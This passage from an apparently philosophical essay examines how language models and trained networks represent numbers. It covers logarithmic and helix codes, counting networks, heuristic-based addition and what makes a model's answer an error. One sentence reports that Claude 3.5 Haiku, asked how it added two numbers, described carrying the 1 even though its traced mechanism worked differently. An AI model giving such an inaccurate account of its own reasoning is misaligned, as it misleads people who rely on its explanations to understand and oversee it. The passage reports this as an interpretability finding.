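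Another objection, from the commentary printed just before Barth and Shusterman's, concerns when the system is accurate. If there are nine dots, "eight" is wrong but "roughly eight" is right. The imprecision would then belong to what the system represents, not just to how it represents it. Clarke and Beck allow that the system might represent a range such as 5 to 9, or a set of probabilities, but they say this cannot account for all the imprecision. If people who saw ten dots represented a range centred on 10, they should be able to report its midpoint reliably, and they cannot.

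This does not settle whether a given response to nine dots is a mistake, which is the most important question for anyone who thinks content determines accuracy. A success-based account could settle it for a network by appeal to what training rewarded. If training rewarded only exact answers, a state that led to 38 when the sum was 37 would be mistaken. If training rewarded any answer within 5% of the sum, the same state might represent "about 37" and be accurate.

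### Ratios and rational numbers

Clarke and Beck also claim that the system represents rational numbers, such as 3.5, as well as whole ones. In one experiment, infants aged 10 to 12 months saw two jars of lollipops. One held 16 pink and 4 black, and the other held 24 pink and 96 black. The experimenter took one lollipop from each jar, keeping it hidden, and infants who preferred pink went to the one from the first jar, even though the second jar held more pink ones. The infants might have compared areas of colour, but children aged six to eight succeeded at a similar task when numerals replaced the coloured objects.

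Christopher Peacocke objects that recognising 6:4 and 12:8 as the same ratio is not yet representing a single number. Brian Ball suggests testing for addition, since one can add ½ and ¼ but not the ratios 1:2 and 1:4. Clarke and Beck welcome the test but know of no experiment that has carried it out, so for now the evidence supports ratios better than rational numbers. They find no evidence that the system represents irrational numbers such as √2.

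### Compressed number codes in language models

Weber's law would follow if the system placed numbers on a logarithmic scale with equal noise throughout. On such a scale, equal ratios take up equal distances, so 10 is as far from 100 as 100 is from 1,000. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, looked for this spacing in six models. They prompted each model to repeat numbers from 1 to 20 and from around successive powers of ten. They projected the model's states onto the line along which they varied most, and estimated the factor by which the gaps between successive groups of numbers grew. Even spacing of the numbers would give a factor of about 10, and logarithmic spacing would give a factor of 1.

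The factors ranged from 0.54 in Pythia 2.8B to 1.33 in Llama 3.2 1B, so all six were much closer to logarithmic than to even spacing. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the states followed the order of the numbers only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.41.

The argument from confounds is strong here because larger numbers have longer numerals, and the number of digits grows with the logarithm of the number. AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the test with random strings of letters of matching lengths. In Pythia, the letter strings gave almost the same factor, 0.53, and followed the order of their lengths nearly as well as the numbers had followed their own order. Length may therefore explain much of the compression in that model. It is a less likely explanation in Llama 2 7B and GPT-2 Large, where the letter strings were much less well ordered.

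*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) reduced this problem by using 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, of which 25 are single tokens in Llama 3 8B. At the best layers, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variation in the distances between states, while differences between the numbers themselves explained 14% to 32%. Cacioli also asked models which of two expressions, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", stood for the larger quantity. Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when the larger quantity was 5% greater to 89% when it was three times as great. Mistral 7B had similarly compressed states, but its accuracy depended more on the difference between the quantities than on their ratio.

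To test whether Llama used the compressed scale, Cacioli shifted the model's states along the direction that best predicted the logarithm. At layer 5, this changed the probability of an answer by an average of 2.8 percentage points, about four times the effect of shifting them in random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the effect was only slightly larger than for random directions. So if content requires a correspondence that the model uses, the scale at layer 23 is a weak candidate for fixing what the states represent in this task. The test does not rule it out, because later layers might use size in a way that a shift along one direction doesn't reveal.

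Cacioli's results don't exclude periodic codes either. Of the 17 test numbers from 10 upwards, all except the number 15 are multiples of 10, so those 16 share a position on circles of periods 2, 5 and 10. Cacioli planned to look for waves only if the logarithmic model fitted poorly enough, which it never did.

The compression could also come from text. Cacioli found that the frequency of a whole number *n* in 500,000 web documents was roughly proportional to *n*^−0.77. According to the theory of efficient coding, a system with limited capacity should give more room to more frequent values, which here would produce roughly logarithmic spacing. A model could acquire a compressed scale from the frequencies of numerals, without exposure to collections. Cacioli did not vary the frequencies, so this remains a hypothesis.

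Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, found related patterns in the states of BERT, GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models for the numbers 1 to 9. Two states were more similar when their numbers were closer together or had a ratio nearer to 1. People take longer to compare such numbers, and Hu and colleagues used similarity as a substitute for response time, so their results describe the spacing of the states, not how well the models tell numbers apart. In Qwen2.5-Math, the direction that separates odd from even was almost at right angles to the direction for size, so one state can carry both kinds of information with little interference.

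### Networks trained to match a count

A closer counterpart to the animal experiments would be a network that responds to how many items it receives. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to read between 1 and 20 item tokens followed by a signal, then produce the same number of response tokens and stop. The networks never saw a numeral. Training left out sequences of 4, 9, 14 and 17 items, but the networks that Grant and colleagues analysed were more than 99% accurate on tests that included those lengths.

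Some of the networks were recurrent, so they had to carry the count forward in a single state. When items and responses used different tokens, part of this state behaved like a counter that went up with each item and down with each response. Grant and colleagues copied that part from one run into another, and the network usually produced the number of responses that the copied count predicted. In one small network, copying along a single direction made 83% of trials completely correct. When items and responses shared a token, a more flexible mapping worked equally well for a single counter and for two separate counts, so the interventions did not determine which the network had.

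The copying failed more often with larger counts and when the two counts were further apart. Grant and colleagues compare this to the effects of size and distance in people. The comparison holds for size but not for distance, since people distinguish numbers more easily when the numbers are further apart. The networks were also trained more on small counts, because every long sequence passes through them first.

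These networks meet several of the demands made in the debate about animals. Some transformers partly relied on position in the sequence, an obvious confound. Grant and colleagues removed this confound in further training by inserting blank tokens that the network had to ignore. As with the joined dots, the right answer then depended on what counted as an item.

Bermúdez's proposal fits the transformers better than the recurrent networks. At each step, the two-layer transformers went back over the whole sequence without keeping a running total. They in effect added 1 for every item and subtracted 1 for every response, and stopped when the result was 0. This is close to checking that two collections match. A recurrent network cannot look back, so it must have stored the number of items by the time the signal arrives. By Clarke and Beck's standard, its counter is therefore the better candidate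 for representing number. A success-based account supports the same conclusion, because the correct moment to stop depends on the number of items and not on what a numeral means.

### Which numbers a helix code could represent

The circles found in language models do not follow Weber's law. The table gives the distance between two numbers on a logarithmic scale, on an evenly spaced line and on a circle of period 10.

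| Pair | Ratio | Logarithmic scale (base 10) | Even line | Circle of period 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.301 | 1 | 36° |
| 10 and 20 | 2 | 0.301 | 10 | 0° |
| 20 and 40 | 2 | 0.301 | 20 | 0° |
| 51 and 52 | 1.02 | 0.008 | 1 | 36° |

Under Weber's law, 1 and 2 should be as easy to tell apart as 10 and 20, and 51 and 52 should be much harder. The helix's period-10 circle separates 51 from 52 as well as it separates 1 from 2, but doesn't separate 10 from 20 at all, so it isn't an imprecise code for size. If it represents anything numerical, it represents the remainder after division by 10, and the helix's other circles represent remainders after division by other numbers.

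The helix's line is the part most like the approximate number system, because it preserves order and can be read only roughly. In GPT-J, numbers up to 99 are nearly evenly spaced along the line, so it would follow Weber's law only if the states for larger numbers were noisier. The line could represent the approximate size of a whole number, or help represent a particular whole number when combined with the circles. For example, if the line puts a number near 40 and the period-10 circle gives it a last digit of 7, the number is probably 37.

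The point on the line halfway between 37 and 38 need not represent 37.5. Clarke and Beck, drawing on work by Laurence and Margolis, argue that content need not be as finely divided as the states that carry it. For example, the voltage in a digital computer varies continuously but stands for 0 or 1. The halfway state would be a good candidate for representing 37.5 if a model used it to succeed at a task such as dividing 75 by 2. Adding whole numbers gives no reason to think the state represents 37.5, and neither the line nor the circles give any reason to think the model represents irrational numbers.

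None of these contents has to be about a collection. Four couples are eight people, so a model that represents how many people there are should treat the two descriptions alike in that respect. Cacioli's results on units suggest that models may not do this reliably. In Llama and Mistral, the states for equal amounts in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, were less similar than the states for different amounts in the same unit.

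## Networks that add by many partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models add using a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each cover some problems and favour some answers. This conflicts with the helix account, on which a model adds by one procedure, with neurons turning the codes for two numbers into a code for their sum. If Nikankin and colleagues are right, a model's states may match addition only in part, and it is less clear what those states represent.

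### Sorting neurons into rules

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on problems such as "226 − 68 =", with both numbers between 0 and 300. They replaced parts of each model's activity with average values to find which parts the answers depend on. For addition in Llama 3 8B, six attention heads and the blocks of neurons preserved 97% of the correct answer's score, where 0% means every part has been replaced with its average. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough.

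They then recorded when each of these neurons was active and which answers it favoured. For addition, they looked for four kinds of rule:

- *Range*: an input or the answer lies in a certain interval, such as 240 to 270.
- *Remainder*: an input or the answer leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 after division by 5.
- *Digit pattern*: an input or the answer has certain digits in certain places, such as 5 in the tens place.
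- *Identical inputs*: the two numbers are the same.

Suppose a rule covers 1,000 problems. To test whether a neuron follows it, the researchers took the 1,000 problems on which the neuron was most active, or on which it contributed most to the correct answer, and counted how many the rule covers. They assigned the neuron to the rule if the overlap was at least 60%. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 neurons they examined for each operation followed at least one rule.

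A random selection of problems would overlap with a last-digit rule by about 10%, so 60% is far above chance. But a neuron can pass while missing 40% of the problems it should respond to, and the long list of possible ranges, remainders and patterns gives it many chances to pass. Nikankin and colleagues chose the 60% cut-off by estimating by hand how many neurons each cut-off would misclassify.

It is harder to say how much of the models' accuracy the rules explain. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covers fell by an average of 29%, from an average of 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. In another experiment, they switched off the neurons that best fit the rules for a given problem. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from other rules. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per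 layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero. The rules can therefore be used to predict which neurons the model needs for a problem. The evidence would be stronger if researchers replaced each neuron with an idealised version of its rule, as Nanda and colleagues did with wave formulas, and the model still added correctly.

The rules accumulated gradually during Pythia's training. The model's accuracy already depended on them when it first became good at arithmetic, and Nikankin and colleagues found no sign of a change of method like the one in grokking.

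### Two paths to 95

The commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku also seems to combine partial rules. Researchers who traced how it adds 36 and 59 found two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60, which activates a state for sums near 92. The other path handles last digits: a state that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 activates a state for sums ending in 5. Together the two paths give 95.

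They can do so because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in each digit. If the estimate places the sum in the window from *L* to *L* + 9, and the last digit is *d*, then

answer = *L* + (the remainder of *d* − *L* after division by 10)

An estimate of 92 might give the window from 88 to 97. Then *d* − *L* is 5 − 88 = −83, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 10, and the answer is 88 + 7 = 95. Any window that starts between 86 and 95 gives the same answer. A window that starts at 85 gives 85, and one that starts at 96 gives 105. So a small error in the estimate doesn't change the answer, but an error just large enough to move the window's start outside that range makes the answer wrong by 10.

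The estimate still has to be more accurate than rounding both numbers to the nearest ten. Rounding turns 36 + 59 into 40 + 60 = 100, which is equally close to 95 and 105. It turns 34 + 54 into 30 + 50 = 80, and the nearest number ending in 8 is 78, not the correct sum, 88.

This method has no separate step for carrying, because the estimate already includes the extra ten. But when asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method, including carrying the 1.

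Interventions show that the two paths are partly independent. When the researchers suppressed the state for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which keeps the 9 in the tens place. Suppressing the states for approximate size left the last-digit path mostly unaffected. The model also uses the rule for 6 and 9 outside written sums. The state for this rule is active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). Replacing it with the state for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

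### Whether the rules conflict with the helix

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research into work that finds an algorithm and work that finds heuristics, and offers a layer-by-layer account of Llama 3 8B to connect the two. They are easier to connect than those labels suggest, because a neuron can take a periodic representation of a number as input and implement a heuristic rule.

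Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with lines and waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. Let *s* be the sum, and suppose that a neuron receives the wave

cos(2π(*s* − 5)/10)

This equals 1 when the sum ends in 5, about 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, and less for every other ending. If the neuron is active only when its input exceeds 0.9, it implements the rule "the answer ends in 5". A slower wave can produce a range rule in the same way. The wave cos(2π(*s* − 92)/100) exceeds 0.94 for sums from 87 to 97 and again from 187 to 197, but the line in the helix could separate the two ranges.

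*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, an older study, reports a similar division of work, in which low-frequency waves approximate the size of the answer and high-frequency waves determine properties such as whether it is odd or even. Even the Clock circuit combines partial rules, since it needs several circles to separate the right answer clearly from the alternatives. In Llama, the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found fall into groups by period, so one could describe them either as parts of a helix or as a set of remainder rules.

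The two studies of GPT-J also agree on where the answer appears. Nikankin and colleagues could read it reliably from layer 17, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum.

The rules and the helix do not fully agree. The helix formulas preserve only about three quarters of the performance of GPT-J's most important neurons. Nikankin and colleagues' list of rules includes remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13, but omits larger divisors that no neuron matched. This implies that some neurons matched the rules they kept, although the helix's circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, do not supply those remainders. They also found a neuron in Llama's first layer that responds to numbers near 17 and near 170, which suggests sensitivity to written digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark themselves cite Llama neurons that look unlike those they found in GPT-J. The rules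 and the helix are therefore compatible descriptions of much of GPT-J's addition, but Llama probably uses some rules that the helix does not capture.

### Why GPT-J's errors are often exactly 10

More than half of GPT-J's wrong answers to two-digit sums are numbers. Most of these are off by exactly 10, more often too low than too high. For 36 + 59, which is 95, these mistakes would be 85 and 105.

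A person who forgot to carry would also answer 85. If GPT-J made this mistake, its answers should be 10 too low more often when the last digits of the inputs add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference. They say this falsifies the hypothesis, which is too strong, because a test can fail to detect a real difference. Still, forgetting to carry cannot explain the answers that are 10 too high.

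They think the model errs when it turns the helix for the sum into an answer. The 693 neurons with most of the direct effect on the output typically raise and lower the scores of possible answers in a repeating pattern. In the final scores, the most common period is 10, so when 95 scores high, 85 and 105 tend to as well. The scores also tend to fall as the numbers get larger, which would explain why answers are more often 10 too low than 10 too high.

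An error of 10 changes the position on only one of the helix's four circles, the one with period 100, so the helix account predicts many such errors. An account with separate rules for size and last digit also predicts them, so the errors do not favour either account. They do count against the idea that the model stored each answer separately, since nothing would then make a miss of exactly 10 especially likely. They also count against the idea that it added only on a line, because it would then more often miss by 1 or 2.

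Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 it got wrong. On average, more neurons had rules that applied to the problems it got wrong, but together those neurons raised the correct answer's score slightly less. The sample is small, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the model fails because its rules don't raise the correct answer's score enough, rather than because it lacks rules for those problems.

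### Two measures of partial correspondence

An isomorphism preserves every sum. When a system's states preserve only some, we can measure the partial correspondence in two ways:

- *Share of sums preserved*: the proportion of pairs for which combining the states for *a* and *b* gives the state for *a* + *b*.
- *Full preservation of a coarser structure*: the states may get some sums wrong, but they always get a certain property of the sum right, such as its last digit.

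A hypothetical device could add two numbers from 0 to 9 with one rule for the last digit of the sum and another for its approximate size. The size rule counts how many inputs are 5 or more and chooses the window 0–9 if there are none, 5–14 if there is one and 10–19 if there are two. The device then gives the number in that window with the right last digit. For 7 + 8, the last digit is 5 and the window is 10–19, so the answer is 15.

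This always works because taking 5 away from each input that is 5 or more leaves two numbers of at most 4, which add up to at most 8. The sum is therefore never more than 8 above the start of the window.

The table compares this device with four others on all 100 pairs.

| Device | Sums right | Last digits right |
|---|---|---|
| Both rules | 100 | 100 |
| Last-digit rule alone | 55 | 100 |
| Size rule alone, always giving the fifth number in the window | 20 | 20 |
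| Both rules, but the size rule is worn and treats 9 as less than 5 | 85 | 100 |
| An exact adder, except that it answers 1 too high when the inputs are equal | 90 | 90 |

The worn device gives 2 for 9 + 3 because it selects the number between 0 and 9 that ends in 2. All 15 of its errors are 10 too low. It preserves a smaller share of sums than the device in the last row, but it fully preserves the structure of last digits, which the other device does not.

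The share also depends on which problems we count. GPT-J gets 80.5% of two-digit sums right, but Nikankin and colleagues measured only 23% when the numbers went up to 300. They used a different prompt, which may account for some of the difference. GPT-J gets the last digit right on at least 87% of two-digit problems, because most of the wrong numbers it gives are off by 10.

### Parts, wholes and thresholds

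One way to handle partial correspondence is to let content come in degrees, but this has the same problem as in grokking. Saying that the worn device's states represent sums to degree 0.85 does not settle whether 2 is a wrong answer to 9 + 3.

A threshold would give a definite answer. Suppose states represent sums if and only if they preserve at least 80% of them. The worn device then represents sums, and its 15 wrong answers are errors. If it deteriorates until only 79 answers are right, its states no longer represent sums, and its wrong answers stop being errors about sums just because the device got worse. A success-based account avoids this because it bases content on the correspondence that explained success while training shaped the states, so later damage adds errors without changing the content. But there is still no good reason to choose a threshold of 80% over 75%. The 60% cut-off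 that Nikankin and colleagues used is a practical way to sort neurons and does not mark the point at which a neuron begins to represent something.

More plausibly, each rule represents a property of the sum, and no single rule represents the sum itself. In the invented device, the last-digit rule represents the remainder after division by 10, and it remains accurate even when the size rule is worn. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, changing a last-digit state changes the end of the answer and can leave its size unchanged. Range rules are also much harder than tens-digit rules to explain as responses to how numerals look, because the numerals from 87 to 97, for example, have no digit in common.

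These contents may belong to groups of neurons rather than to single neurons. A neuron that misses 40% of the problems its rule covers is an unreliable sign of the property, but a group whose members miss different problems can be reliable.

Several rules together can also represent something that none of them represents alone. A ship's latitude places it somewhere on a line around the globe, while its latitude and longitude together give its position. In the invented device, the size count and the last digit together determine the sum. The mapping from these combined states to sums is many-to-one, since 3 + 4 and 7 + 0 have the same sum but different size counts.

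By Shea's standard, something in the system must also respond to the combination, as the last step of the invented device does. In GPT-J, the neurons add their outputs to one vector at the last token, and later layers respond to the helix for the sum in that vector. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the two paths combine in a state for sums ending in 95. The combined states in these models are good candidates for representing the sum, or at least its last two digits, while the separate rules represent coarser properties. Some of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found raise the scores of answers directly. If a model used only such rules, they would combine only in the final scores, and the numeral the model writes would be a better candidate for representing the sum than any state inside it.

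### How a poor match can be an error

The worn device matches addition on only 85 of the 100 pairs, but it matches a different operation on all 100, which is addition with 10 subtracted from the 15 sums it gets wrong. If its states represent whatever they match best, the device never makes an error. The worn five-state device raised the same problem for theories that base content on structure.

A structuralist might prefer simpler operations, which would favour addition over an operation with 15 exceptions. But this preference doesn't settle what a device computes if it uses only the last-digit rule. The rule matches ordinary addition on 55 pairs and addition modulo 10 on all 100, and both operations are simple. The device makes 45 errors if someone built it to total prices, but none if they built it to find last digits. Its structure is the same in both cases, so something else has to set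 the standard for what counts as an error.

Cummins would call this standard the target. For Shea, the standard depends on which correspondence explains the system's success, and the 15 exceptions don't help explain why the worn device succeeds at giving sums.

Once there is a standard, the structure helps locate the error. When the worn device answers 9 + 3 with 2, its last-digit state is correct and its size state is wrong. A checker that only marks answers right or wrong would not distinguish this mistake from an answer of 7.

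If GPT-J answers 85 to 36 + 59, it fails whether its task is to give sums or to predict likely tokens. But if Kantamneni and Tegmark are right about the last step, the state that represents the sum could correctly represent 95 while later neurons turn it into 85. One could test this by reading the helix for the sum on problems that GPT-J gets wrong. If the line and the circle of period 100 give 95 for 36 + 59, the fault is in the later neurons. If they give 85, the state itself misrepresents the sum, because its content depends on the correspondence that explains GPT-J's correct answers.
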